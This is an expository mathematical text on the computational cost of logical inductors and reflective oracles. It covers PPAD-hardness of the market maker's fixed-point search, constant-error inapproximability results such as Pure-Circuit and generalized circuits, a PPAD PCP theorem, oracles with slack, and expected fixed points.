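Suppose for now that there is only one trader. It trades m sentences today, their prices are V = (V₁, …, Vₘ), and Tᵢ(V) is the number of shares of sentence i that it would buy at these prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define a function that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell:

fix(V)ᵢ = max(0, min(1, Vᵢ + Tᵢ(V))).

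The function adds a number of shares to a price, which has no economic meaning, but it is continuous and maps the cube of possible prices to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At a fixed point, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is already 1 and sells it only if its price is already 0, because otherwise the function would move the price.

Now let Wᵢ be 1 if sentence i is true in a world W, and 0 if it is false. The trader's gain in that world is

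T₁(V)(W₁ − V₁) + … + Tₘ(V)(Wₘ − Vₘ).

None of these terms is positive at a fixed point, because nobody can profit by buying a share for a dollar or selling one for nothing. The trader therefore makes no profit in any world, plausible or not.

Suppose a market has one sentence and one trader, who buys 0.7 − V shares at price V. Then fix(V) = V + 0.7 − V = 0.7 for every V, so the price is 0.7 and the trader buys nothing. A trader who buys 0.2 shares at every price pushes the price up to 1, where the trader still buys 0.2 shares but can't make a profit on them.

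The exact price can be irrational. A trader that buys 1/2 − V² shares at price V stops buying at V = 1/√2, the same number that appeared for the liar machine with two queries. The market maker therefore accepts any rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in every world. These gains total at most a dollar over all days, so the trader can't exploit the market. Other tolerances with a finite sum would also work. On day 10 the tolerance is about a tenth of a cent, which allows any price between about 0.697 and 0.701 for the first trader and any price above about 0.995 for the second.

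Garrabrant and colleagues find such prices by brute force. Their algorithm tries the finite lists of rational prices one by one and stops at the first that passes the test. The search always ends because the trader's greatest possible gain changes continuously with the prices, so all rational prices close enough to an exact fixed point pass.

The proof tests each list of prices by going through all 2ᵐ ways of making the m sentences true or false. A faster test adds up the trader's greatest possible gain sentence by sentence, since the trader does best when every sentence it buys is true and every sentence it sells is false. The main difficulty is the number of lists. With ten sentences and prices in steps of a tenth of a cent, there are about 10³⁰, and each further sentence multiplies that by about a thousand.

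### Combining all the traders into one

A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, so the algorithm combines them into a single trader and sets prices for that one. The traders come from a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each program runs for at most as many steps as its polynomial allows, and makes no trade that day if it hasn't produced a valid strategy by then. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere in the list, but only the first n entries take part on day n.

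Adding up their orders would not be enough. If the two traders from the one-sentence example share a market, they together buy 0.9 − V shares, so the price is 0.9. The first trader sells 0.2 shares to the second, so their combined gain is zero, but one profits at the other's expense. If the same trader lost every day, the other could grow rich while their combined gain stayed at zero.

The algorithm prevents this by giving every trader a budget. A trader with a budget of b dollars must never have lost more than b in any plausible world. If it has already lost all of its budget in some world that was plausible at the time, it can't trade any more. Otherwise the algorithm multiplies its order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

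1/max(1, L/R),

where L is the amount that today's order would lose in that world and R is what the trader has left there. If it has 50 cents left in some world and its order would lose a dollar there, the factor is at most 1/2. This factor also depends continuously on today's prices, so the result is still a legitimate strategy.

The combined trader contains one copy of each trader k for each whole-dollar budget b, with the copy's orders multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Even if every copy loses its entire budget, the total loss is Σ b·2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ = 2 dollars. The market maker keeps the total gain below one dollar, so any one copy can contribute at most three dollars. Trader k with budget b therefore gains at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars over all time.

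This is enough to satisfy the criterion. A trader that exploited the market would have a limit on its losses, so a large enough budget would never restrict it. Its copy with that budget would then gain without limit, which is impossible. Each day, the complete algorithm builds the combined trader from the price history and then searches for prices at which this trader gains almost nothing.

### A trader for every Brouwer function

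It follows from these definitions that the market maker's task is PPAD-hard. Take any function f from the cube to itself that one can write as a formula of the permitted kind, and let a trader buy

fᵢ(V) − Vᵢ

shares of each sentence i. Suppose the market maker finds prices V at which this trader gains at most ε in every world. Then f can hardly move V. To see this, choose a world at random by making each sentence i true with probability fᵢ(V), independently of the others. On average, a share of sentence i then gains fᵢ(V) − Vᵢ, which is also the number of shares the trader buys. Its average gain is therefore

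(f₁(V) − V₁)² + … + (fₘ(V) − Vₘ)²,

the squared distance between f(V) and V. Some world gives the trader at least this average, so the squared distance is at most ε. The prices are an approximate fixed point of f, with an error of at most √ε.

For example, with two sentences, let f(V₁, V₂) = (V₂, 1 − V₁), which rotates the square of possible prices a quarter-turn about its centre. The trader buys V₂ − V₁ shares of the first sentence and 1 − V₁ − V₂ of the second. At prices of 50 and 60 cents, it buys 0.1 shares of the first and sells 0.1 of the second. If the first is true and the second false, it gains 5 cents on the first and 6 cents on the second. The squared distance between V and f(V) guarantees only 2 cents, but that is enough to rule out these prices when the tolerance is small. The trader stops trading only when both prices are 50 cents, at the centre of the square.

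A trader can describe a hard instance of End-of-Line with very simple formulas, using the generalized circuits from the reduction to games. Each gate has its own sentence, and the trader buys an amount of that sentence equal to the gate's output minus the sentence's current price. At acceptable prices, every gate's equation holds to within √ε. Gates that compare two numbers have a jump, which the trader has to replace with a steep slope, but this is harmless because the circuits already allow any value near a tie. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that such circuits are hard to solve even with moderate errors, and the market maker's tolerance of 2⁻ⁿ shrinks much faster than those errors.

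These circuits need only addition, multiplication by constants, and maximum and minimum. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a variation that restricts traders to piecewise-linear functions of the prices. This would guarantee that exact rational prices exist, but finding them would still be PPAD-hard. Limiting traders to linear time would not help either, since a trader could still write down a circuit whose size grows with the number of days.

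Conversely, an approximate fixed point of the function fix gives acceptable prices. If fix moves each price by at most η, the trader can gain at most η times the larger of 1 and |Tᵢ(V)| on sentence i. The market maker's task is therefore in PPAD if a computer can evaluate the orders quickly and the orders don't change too steeply, which are the two conditions Yannakakis gives for Scarf's method. Scarf's method could then replace the brute-force search, although it can also take exponentially long. Some permitted formulas don't meet these conditions, because repeated squaring can produce numbers with exponentially many digits.

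### What the reduction leaves open

PPAD-hardness applies to a market maker that must handle any trader. In the full algorithm, the market maker faces only the combined trader, and the reduction doesn't show that this trader produces hard instances. Some of its members are designed to produce them, since a polynomial-time trader can generate a new instance based on cryptography every day. But many other members may trade in the same sentences, and the prices must balance all of their orders.

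A trader who buys f(V) − V shares barely trades and risks almost nothing while the prices stay close to a fixed point of f. If the deductive process later decides the sentences, better-informed traders push the prices towards 0 or 1. The first trader loses money betting against them, and its budget then reduces its influence. PPAD-hardness also concerns all instances of a given size, while the inductor only has to solve the one instance that the combined trader produces each day.

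Prices are easy to compute for many combinations of traders. If each trader j has a fixed opinion pⱼ about a sentence and buys wⱼ(pⱼ − V) shares at price V, with wⱼ positive, the price is the average of the opinions weighted by wⱼ. More generally, when the orders for each sentence depend only on that sentence's price, the market maker can find each price separately by bisection. Hard cases arise only when orders depend on many prices at once, as in the circuits.

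Other logical inductors might also avoid the fixed-point problem. The logical induction criterion restricts the prices, not how they are found, so a very different algorithm could satisfy it.

One can still prove, without using PPAD, that no logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations has prices computable in polynomial time. Suppose a program did compute such prices in polynomial time. For each day n, there is a sentence stating that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader could run the program to find that price and learn whether the sentence was true. It would buy a share for less than 50 cents if the sentence was true, and sell one for at least 50 cents if it was false. The continuity rule allows this because the trader has already computed the price, so its order is a fixed number.

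Each such trade eventually earns a guaranteed profit of at least 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can repeatedly produce guaranteed returns against a logical inductor, because a trader using it could limit its open positions and exploit the market. The program therefore can't exist. Every logical inductor needs more than polynomial time, although this argument doesn't show that it needs exponential time.

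### Costs that would remain if fixed points were free

Even if the market maker could find its fixed points instantly, the algorithm would still have to construct the combined trader. On day 100 it runs 100 programs, and if one of them has a time limit of n¹⁰, that program alone may take 10²⁰ steps. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers.

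The number of budgets can be even larger. The algorithm makes a separate copy of a trader for every whole-dollar budget up to a bound on how much it could ever have traded. A formula that starts with 2 and squares it ten times gives an order for 2¹⁰²⁴ shares, so the number of copies would have more than 300 digits. The construction could avoid this by making each budget twice the previous one, with suitable weights, and then about a thousand copies would be enough.

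Checking the plausible worlds is a more serious obstacle. The market maker's test is easy because it covers all worlds, but checking a trader's budget requires knowing which worlds are still plausible. Suppose a trader with a budget of one dollar has bought two shares of a sentence at 50 cents each. It has used up its budget exactly when some plausible world makes the sentence false. When the sentence is a long logical formula, deciding this is NP-complete. The algorithm as written also turns the budget rule into a formula that takes a minimum over all plausible worlds, and m sentences can have 2ᵐ of them. The combined trader's formula can therefore be exponentially long before the search for prices begins.

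Garrabrant and colleagues note in the 2017 version of their paper that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. Limiting traders to, for example, n² steps would make the inductor faster but weaken its guarantees, because it would learn fewer patterns.

The forum post *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit a logical inductor's prices if only days 2^(2ⁿ) are counted, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Time exponential in n is only polynomial in 2^(2ⁿ), so an ordinary polynomial-time trader could imitate an exponential-time trader on those days and do nothing on the others. The choice of time limit therefore depends partly on how one counts days. The sixth of these days is day 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion.

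### How long until the prices are right?

For each sentence, the prices of a logical inductor converge, and the limit is 1 if the sentence has a proof. Yet no computable function can bound how long this takes. Suppose f(φ, ε) always gave a day after which the price of a provable sentence φ stays above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether any sentence φ has a proof, by running two searches at the same time:

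- The first looks for a proof of φ.
- The second looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ has a proof, the first search finds it, and the second never succeeds, by the definition of f. If φ has no proof, a logical inductor's limiting price for it is below 1, so the second search succeeds once b and n are large enough. One of the two searches therefore always ends with the right answer. But no program can decide provability in a theory that can describe computations, so f can't be computable.

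This result applies to every logical inductor, however it computes its prices. It resembles the result that nobody can compute how long to run the search for a reflective oracle, but the two theories have different guarantees at a finite time. A logical inductor can produce its prices for day n on a computer, and these are correct outputs of the algorithm, though they may be far from their limits.

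Logical inductors have stronger guarantees for sequences of sentences. If a polynomial-time program generates a theorem φₙ for each day n, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1, even if the theorems take far longer than n days to prove. This also happens only in the limit, and the proof that the algorithm works gives weak bounds on the waiting time. It allows a trader in position 100 of the list with a budget of one dollar to gain up to 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, or about 8 × 10³⁰. If the trader gained 50 cents a day from an obvious mispricing, this bound would allow the mispricing to last more than 10³¹ days. Traders earlier in the list could correct the mistake much sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

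### Attempts at practical versions

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime" and are not meant for practical use. They compare logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an uncomputable ideal for predicting observations that has inspired practical ways of combining predictions. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a limited collection of constant-time and linear-time traders, then finding approximately stable prices by a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. In 2016 they described this as an experiment still to be done. It could succeed despite PPAD-hardness, because the traders in a narrow subject might never produce a hard instance. But unless every PPAD problem can be solved quickly, no such method can work quickly for all traders, so success in a few subjects would not show that the method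 is fast in general.

The algorithm also works on every sentence that any trader mentions and cannot focus on a question someone wants answered. *Variations of the Garrabrant inductor*, another forum post, considers running the traders first on a chosen sentence and then on others in proportion to their influence on the first sentence's price. Its author expects that proving this speeds up the decision would be difficult, and does not know whether it would work in practice.

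The small PyPI package *Logical induction in Python* implements the original algorithm, favoring simplicity over efficiency. In its example, the inductor receives two statements in turn. After the first, it gives "the sky is blue" a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a price of 0. These prices are inconsistent, but the logical induction criterion allows any finite number of such mistakes.

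## Is an approximate fixed point cheaper, and which guarantees survive it?

A point that a function barely moves is much easier to find than a point close to a true fixed point, and most of the two theories' guarantees require only the easier one. But when a prediction has many parts, finding even the easier one can be PPAD-hard, even if a large error is allowed.

### Barely moving is not the same as being close

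An approximate fixed point, which a function f moves only slightly, can be far from any true fixed point. For example, f(x) = min(1, x + 0.01) on the interval from 0 to 1 moves 0 by only 0.01, but its only true fixed point is 1. Being close to a true fixed point is a stronger requirement when f stretches distances by at most a factor of λ, because f then moves any point within δ of a true fixed point by at most (λ + 1)δ. A small movement guarantees closeness only for special functions, such as those that multiply every distance by at most some c < 1. If such a function moves a point by ε, that point lies within ε/(1 − c) of the function's fixed point.

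Even with a much smaller error, an approximate fixed point can be far from a true one. A circuit that starts with 1/2 and squares it n times produces 2 to the power −2ⁿ. If this number replaces the 0.01 in the example, ten squarings make f move 0 by only about 10⁻³⁰⁸, although 1 is still the only fixed point. Guaranteeing a point near a true fixed point would require an error tolerance with exponentially many digits. Piecewise-linear circuits can't produce such tiny numbers, so a polynomial number of digits is enough for them, and linear programming can then find an exact fixed point in the same linear piece.

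Etessami and Yannakakis showed that finding a point that f barely moves is in PPAD under the two conditions for Scarf's method, so a computer can at least check an answer quickly. Nobody knows a quick way to check whether a point is near a true fixed point. In three-player games, finding such a point is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, even with an error just below 1/2. A quick check would therefore settle the old question of whether the square-root-sum problem is in NP.

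An approximate fixed point, one that barely moves, is enough to protect an agent's payoff, because the agent's losses depend on how far its predictions are from what happens when everyone acts on them. But it is not enough to predict what the agents will do. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times. In each round they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If both players cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on, they get 300 points each. The most either can gain by deviating is 2 points, by defecting in the last round, so this is an approximate equilibrium with a very small error. In every exact equilibrium, however, both players defect in all 100 rounds and get 100 points each.

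### Constant error in many dimensions

The hardness results for two-player games allow an error of 1/nᶜ, which shrinks as the game grows. A fixed error of, say, 1% might be enough for a reflective agent. This makes the search easy when the number of dimensions and λ are also fixed, because a fine enough grid then has a fixed number of cells. But in n dimensions, a grid with 100 points along each side has 100ⁿ points. An oracle has one dimension for each query, and a market has one for each sentence, so a fixed error may not make their fixed points easier to find.

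Approximation does not make the problem easier in the worst case. Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points, approximately solving generalized circuits, and finding approximate equilibria in games with many players are all PPAD-hard at some constant error. The argument for Brouwer functions builds on a construction that Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis used in 1989. The difficult step is converting such a function into a circuit whose gates all make constant errors.

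The function divides the cube into smaller cubes and uses a different rule in each. The circuit evaluating it must compare coordinates with the boundaries, and near a boundary a comparison can return anything. Daskalakis and colleagues averaged over a cluster of points around x, but in n dimensions this takes exponentially many points. Chen, Deng and Teng instead used copies of x shifted along the diagonal. Each copy may be close to a boundary in a different coordinate, so the method needs polynomially many points, packed closely together, and this forced the error to shrink as n grew.

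Rubinstein's function moves points in nearly the same way on all sides of a corner where several boundaries meet. Near a corner, the circuit therefore doesn't have to determine which small cube a point is in. Everywhere else at most one boundary is close, so a constant number of shifted points is enough, and at most one of them gives a wrong value. The circuit also has logical gates that turn a value near 0 or 1 into one that is off by at most ε, however many gates came before, so errors don't build up.

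In the resulting games, each player has two actions, plays a separate two-player game with each of at most three neighbours, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Even for games this simple, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant error.

### How large the error can get

Rubinstein's proof does not determine how large the constant can be. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2022) introduced a problem that gives much better constants. Each variable in it is 0, 1 or ⊥ (undecided). A NOT gate reverses 0 and 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. For all other inputs, the outputs of these two gates are unrestricted, so a circuit made only of them can be solved by leaving every variable undecided. The third gate, PURIFY, which has one input and two outputs, rules this out. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it,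 and if the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1. With this gate, the problem is PPAD-complete.

By imitating these gates with the arithmetic gates of generalized circuits, Deligkas and colleagues proved that generalized circuits are PPAD-hard for every error below 1/10. In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, found the exact limit. The problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6, and a polynomial-time algorithm solves it for every constant error from 1/6 up. (At exactly 1/6 it becomes PPAD-complete if all the gates' conditions are strict inequalities.)

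One of their constructions imitates PURIFY with six gates. From the input u, the circuit computes

- r = 1 − u
- s = min(1, 2u)
- a, which is 1 if u < r and 0 if u > r
- d = min(1, r + a)
- the first output, which is 1 if a < s and 0 if a > s
- the second output, which is 1 if d < u and 0 if d > u.

With exact gates, both outputs equal u when u is 0 or 1. If u = 1/2, the comparison that produces a is a tie, so a can take any value, but at least one output is still definite. If a is below 1, the first output is 1. If a equals 1, then d = 1 and the second output is 0.

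Now let every gate be off by up to ε, and suppose u represents 1, so it is at least 1 − ε. Then r can be as large as 2ε, a as large as ε, and d as large as 4ε. The last comparison has to detect that u is larger than d, and the gap between them may be only 1 − 5ε. A comparison is reliable only if the gap exceeds ε, which requires 1 − 5ε > ε, or ε < 1/6.

For errors of 1/6 or more, the algorithm starts with every variable undecided and repeatedly works out what the gates imply about their values. Each update adds information and is never undone, so the algorithm finishes in polynomially many steps. At an error of 1/6, every final value is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 5/6. At an error of 1/2, no computation is needed because setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies every gate.

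The limit of 1/6 is specific to these gates. Direct reductions from Pure-Circuit show that other fixed-point problems stay hard at larger errors.

### Two players can sample

With a fixed number of players, allowing a constant error makes equilibria easier to find. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every two-player game has approximate equilibria in which each player randomizes over only a few actions. For a game where each player has n actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, they take an exact equilibrium, draw k actions at random from each player's strategy, and let each player choose uniformly from the drawn list.

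The average payoff of any one action against the drawn list differs from its payoff against the original strategy by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). There are 2n actions in total, so if k is larger than 2 ln(4n)/ε², all 2n payoffs are accurate to within ε/2 with positive probability. Every drawn action was a best reply in the exact equilibrium, so its payoff is then within ε of the best reply's.

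The argument starts from an equilibrium that nobody has found, but it proves that suitable lists exist, so an algorithm can try all pairs of lists of length k and test each pair. This takes n^(O(log n/ε²)) steps, which is quasi-polynomial time because the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,660 draws per player when n is a thousand and 3,040 when n is a million, so trying all such lists is still far beyond any computer.

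Nobody expects two-player games to be PPAD-hard at a constant error, because this algorithm would then solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. But *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved that, for some constant error, the algorithm is close to the best possible. Under PPAD-ETH, which survived the refutation of ETH, finding an equilibrium with that error takes n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) steps, where o(1) goes to zero as n grows. Roughly speaking, the proof encodes an End-of-Line instance of length L as a game with N = 2^(√L) actions. Since N^(log₂ N) = 2ᴸ, a much faster method for the game would solve End-of-Line faster than PPAD-ETH allows.

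In two-player games, an approximate equilibrium is easy to find if the error can be large. Three steps are enough for an error of 1/2. The algorithm picks any action i for the first player, finds the second player's best reply j to i, and then finds the first player's best reply k to j. The first player mixes i and k equally, and the second plays j. Half of the time the first player uses the best reply to j, and half of the time j is the best reply to the first player's action, so neither player can gain more than 1/2 by switching. Deng and colleagues report that the best polynomial-time algorithm, from 2026, achieves an error of about 0.31. Nobody knows how hard the problem is for errors between that and Rubinstein's much smaller constant.

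### Every constant error below 1

For a larger fixed number k of players, the classical polynomial-time algorithms achieve an error of 1 − 1/k. As k grows, this approaches 1, which is no guarantee at all when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Deng and colleagues asked whether a single error below 1 might be achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players. Under PPAD-ETH it is not, because for every constant ε below 1 there is a number of players C for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.

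Their proof turns a hard game G into a game H with C players. Each player of H submits a list of t entries, one per round, and each entry names an action for every player of G. All lists start with equal weight. In each round, a filter cuts the weight of lists whose current entry does badly against the average of what the others submitted, until a fixed fraction q of that round's starting weight is left. A player earns 1 if the filter never cuts their list, and 0 otherwise. At most qᵗ of the weight survives all t rounds, so the average payoff is at most qᵗ. With q = 1/2 and t = 7, that is less than 0.01.

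Deng and colleagues then test whether the strategies in H yield an approximate equilibrium of G in some round. If they do not, every round contains so many bad entries that the filter can use all its cuts on them. A player who submits the best entry in every round would then almost certainly avoid the cuts and earn close to 1, so every player could gain almost 1 by switching to that list. No ε-approximate equilibrium of H allows such a gain if t and C are large enough, so any such equilibrium must yield an approximate equilibrium of G.

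The hard games need more players as the allowed error grows. An error of 0.9 requires at least 11 players, because the classical algorithms already achieve that error for up to ten. The result also covers profiles in which any fixed fraction below 100% of the players may play arbitrarily badly.

### When some gates may fail altogether

So far every gate has had to hold at least approximately. A weaker requirement is that most gates hold approximately, with no constraint on the rest. For NP, the PCP theorem settled the corresponding question in the 1990s. It showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be made true from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a certain constant fraction of the clauses. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", a proof in which a checker who reads a few randomly chosen places has a good chance of noticing any mistake.

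Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured a version of the PCP theorem for PPAD in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). They proposed that, for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates of a generalized circuit to within ε. The title refers to the equivalent conjecture that it is hard to find strategies for a game in which almost all players are almost best-responding.

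They hoped to adapt a proof of the original PCP theorem, but every known proof relies on a component that works only with discrete values, and the gates of a generalized circuit use continuous values. They therefore asked for a version of PPAD with discrete constraints. Pure-Circuit, which has three values, is such a version. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) proved that the conjecture is equivalent to a statement about Pure-Circuit with failing gates.

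In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture. OpenAI published the proof on 6 October, among the mathematical results announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Quasilinear means that the circuit is longer than the original instance by at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the instance's size, as a multiplicative factor. Under PPAD-ETH, finding values that satisfy most of the gates therefore takes almost exponential time in the size of the circuit.

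Several results that had depended on the conjecture now hold without it. For example, in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (2026), Panageas, Shein and colleagues studied a market in which people use artificial money to buy chances of getting a dormitory room. Assuming the conjecture, they proved that finding equilibrium prices to within a constant error is PPAD-hard even if every person's utility for every room is 0, 1/2 or 1. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses the conjecture for equilibria in which players may coordinate.

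The problem can be solved in polynomial time if a large enough fraction δ of the gates is allowed to fail. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give an algorithm for every constant δ above 1/5. It ignores some of the gates, chosen so that the feedback loops among the rest fall into groups of bounded size, and solves each group by trying all values on a coarse grid.

### Oracles with slack

A reflective oracle may randomize only when a program's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the threshold. An oracle with slack ε may answer either way whenever that probability is within ε of the threshold, but outside that range it must still always answer correctly.

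Slack removes the irrational numbers. For the variant of the liar machine that makes its query twice, an exact oracle needs q = 1/√2. With slack 0.01, q = 0.71 is good enough, because 1 − 0.71² is about 0.496. For a finite list of programs, let Pᵢ(x) again be the probability that program i outputs 1 when the oracle's answer probabilities are x. Replace each xᵢ by

(Pᵢ(x) − pᵢ + ε)/(2ε),

cut off at 0 and 1. This function is continuous, and its fixed points are answer probabilities that an oracle with slack ε may use. An approximate fixed point is also enough, if one constructs the function with half the slack and keeps the other half for rounding values near 0 and 1. For programs described by a list of states, none of which a run visits twice, slack therefore takes the problem from FIXP down to PPAD.

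With an approximate fixed point, an agent's actions are still close to optimal. A two-action agent asks the oracle about a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of the two actions. The oracle may answer either way only if this probability is within ε of the threshold 1/2, which means that the payoffs differ by at most 2ε. Every action that the agent takes with positive probability therefore has an expected payoff within 2ε of the best one. If all players are such agents, they play a 2ε-well-supported equilibrium.

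A well-supported equilibrium is a stronger guarantee than an approximate equilibrium, which limits only a player's average loss. If one action is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, a player who takes the first action 1% of the time loses only 0.01 on average, but that action itself falls short by 1. The difference matters for graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others. With two actions per player, choosing each half the time is always a 1/2-approximate equilibrium. But Deng and colleagues report that Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding a well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant error below 1, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1.

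An oracle that answers the queries of such a game's players with slack ε gives a 2ε-well-supported equilibrium. Since 2ε is below 1 whenever ε is below 1/2, finding the oracle's answers is PPAD-hard for every constant slack below 1/2. With a slack of 1/2 it is trivial, because every probability is within 1/2 of the threshold of 1/2 and so any answer is allowed.

Building Pure-Circuit directly out of programs confirms this. Every query has threshold 1/2 and represents 0 if the oracle always answers 0, 1 if it always answers 1, and ⊥ otherwise. A NOT gate is a program that makes one query and outputs the opposite of the answer. An OR gate is a program that makes two queries and outputs 1 if either answer is 1. If the inputs force an output, the program produces it with certainty, so any oracle with slack below 1/2 must answer correctly.

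For a PURIFY gate, two programs each make the same query k times. The first outputs 1 only if all k answers are 1, and the second outputs 1 if at least one is. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. If x is at most 1/2, the first program outputs 1 with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. If x is at least 1/2, the second outputs 0 with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Once 2⁻ᵏ is smaller than 1/2 − ε, the oracle must give a definite answer about at least one of the programs, which is what PURIFY requires. If the slack ε is 0.4, each program needs four queries, and if it is 0.49, each needs seven.

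The same programs extend the PCP theorem to oracles. Each gate uses at most two queries, so an oracle that breaks its rule on a small enough constant fraction of queries still evaluates most gates correctly. Finding such an oracle's answers is therefore also PPAD-hard.

Slack does not make an oracle that covers all programs computable. The program D, which showed that no computer can calculate the answers to within 1/4, is deterministic and always halts. It outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, so the oracle must still answer correctly about it at a threshold of 1/2 for any slack below 1/2. The chains of programs that solve PSPACE problems under a time limit are also deterministic, so they still work. Slack does prevent testing a logical formula with a tiny threshold, because the oracle can no longer distinguish a probability of 2⁻ⁿ from 0.

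### Errors that add up

An agent with more actions or a longer future needs a smaller slack ε. If it compares m actions one after another and keeps the winner each time, it can lose up to 2ε per comparison, or 2ε(m − 1) in total. A knockout tournament reduces this to 2ε times the number of rounds. For 16 actions and a slack of 0.01, the largest possible loss falls from 0.30 to 0.08. An agent that decides in every period and discounts the future by a factor γ per period can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) overall. With γ = 0.99, it needs a slack of 0.0005 to limit the loss to at most a tenth of the largest possible payoff.

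Learning over an endless game is more sensitive to slack, which lets a player find out an opponent's probabilities only approximately. Suppose the opponent plays heads half the time, and the player's closest hypothesis puts the probability at 0.51 in every round. After a million rounds, the probability that this hypothesis assigns to the observed moves is typically about 10⁻⁸⁷ times their true probability. However much initial weight the hypothesis has, the player's beliefs no longer contain the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires.

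The player's forecasts may be off by only one percentage point, so the loss in any one round can remain small, but the convergence theorem no longer applies. Since the loss per round is proportional to the square of the error, a slack proportional to 1/n in round n would avoid this problem, as long as the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

### How much error the market maker can allow

The market maker of a logical inductor also needs only prices that its function barely changes, because the criterion limits what traders can gain and doesn't require exact fixed points. Any daily tolerances work if their sum is finite. If the market maker allows 1/n² dollars on day n instead of 2⁻ⁿ, the tolerances add up to about 1.64 dollars. The bound on the total profit of trader k with budget b then rises from 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ to about 3.64 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars, and every guarantee in the limit still holds.

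The larger tolerance makes the search much shorter. On day 1,000, the original algorithm needs prices with roughly a thousand binary digits. With a tolerance of 1/n², about 20 digits are enough if the orders don't change too steeply. For m sentences, that reduces the number of price lists to try from about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ᵐ to about 2²⁰ᵐ. The number is still exponential in m, and the problem is still PPAD-hard.

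No constant tolerance would change that. A trader who buys R(fᵢ(V) − Vᵢ) shares of each sentence i gains, in some world, at least R times the squared distance between f(V) and V. If R = 100 and the market maker allows a gain of one dollar, f moves the prices by at most 0.1. When f encodes a generalized circuit, every gate then holds to within 0.1, which is below the limit of 1/6. With the PCP theorem, the tolerance can be even larger. If the market maker lets the trader with R = 1 gain up to c dollars per sentence, the total allowed gain grows with the size of the circuit. The squared errors of the gates then average at most c, so at most a fraction c/η² of the gates can be off by more than η. For a small enough constant c, finding such prices is still PPAD-hard.

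A constant tolerance would also give up the main guarantee. Suppose the market maker allows a gain of one cent every day, and the only trader buys 0.2 shares of a certain theorem at any price. The market maker can then set the price at 95 cents every day, because the trader gains only 0.2 × 5 cents. If it does, the price never converges to a dollar, and once the theorem appears on the list, the trader's profit grows by a cent a day without limit. A tolerance of 1/n dollars on day n also fails, because the permitted gains still add up without limit, although they total only about 14 dollars over the first million days.

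With a constant tolerance of one cent, the algorithm still limits how fast a trader can make money. In N days, trader k with budget b can gain at most 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ × (2 + 0.01N) dollars. With a budget of one dollar, the first trader on the list can gain at most 8 dollars plus 4 cents a day. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the limit grows by more than 10²⁸ dollars a day.

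## Can averaging over many predictions replace a single fixed point?

An approximate fixed point is a single prediction that must be nearly right. A weaker requirement is a list of predictions that are right on average, even if none is right on its own. Such lists are easy to compute in any number of dimensions. They are enough for one standard notion of equilibrium in ordinary games, but not for an agent whose every prediction must remain true after others have seen it.

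### Predictions that are right on average

Take any function f from a cube to itself. Start from any point x₁, let x₂ = f(x₁), x₃ = f(x₂) and so on, and stop after T points. The average displacement of these points is

((x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ))/T = (xₜ₊₁ − x₁)/T, with t = T,

because everything in between cancels. No coordinate of a point in the cube can change by more than 1 in total, so the average displacement is at most 1/T in each coordinate. A random choice from such a list is called an approximate expected fixed point. A hundred steps bring the average displacement down to 1%, whether the cube has three dimensions or three million, and f does not even have to be continuous. Each further decimal place takes ten times as many steps, but *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* cites a 2025 algorithm that finds expected fixed points in polynomial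 time.

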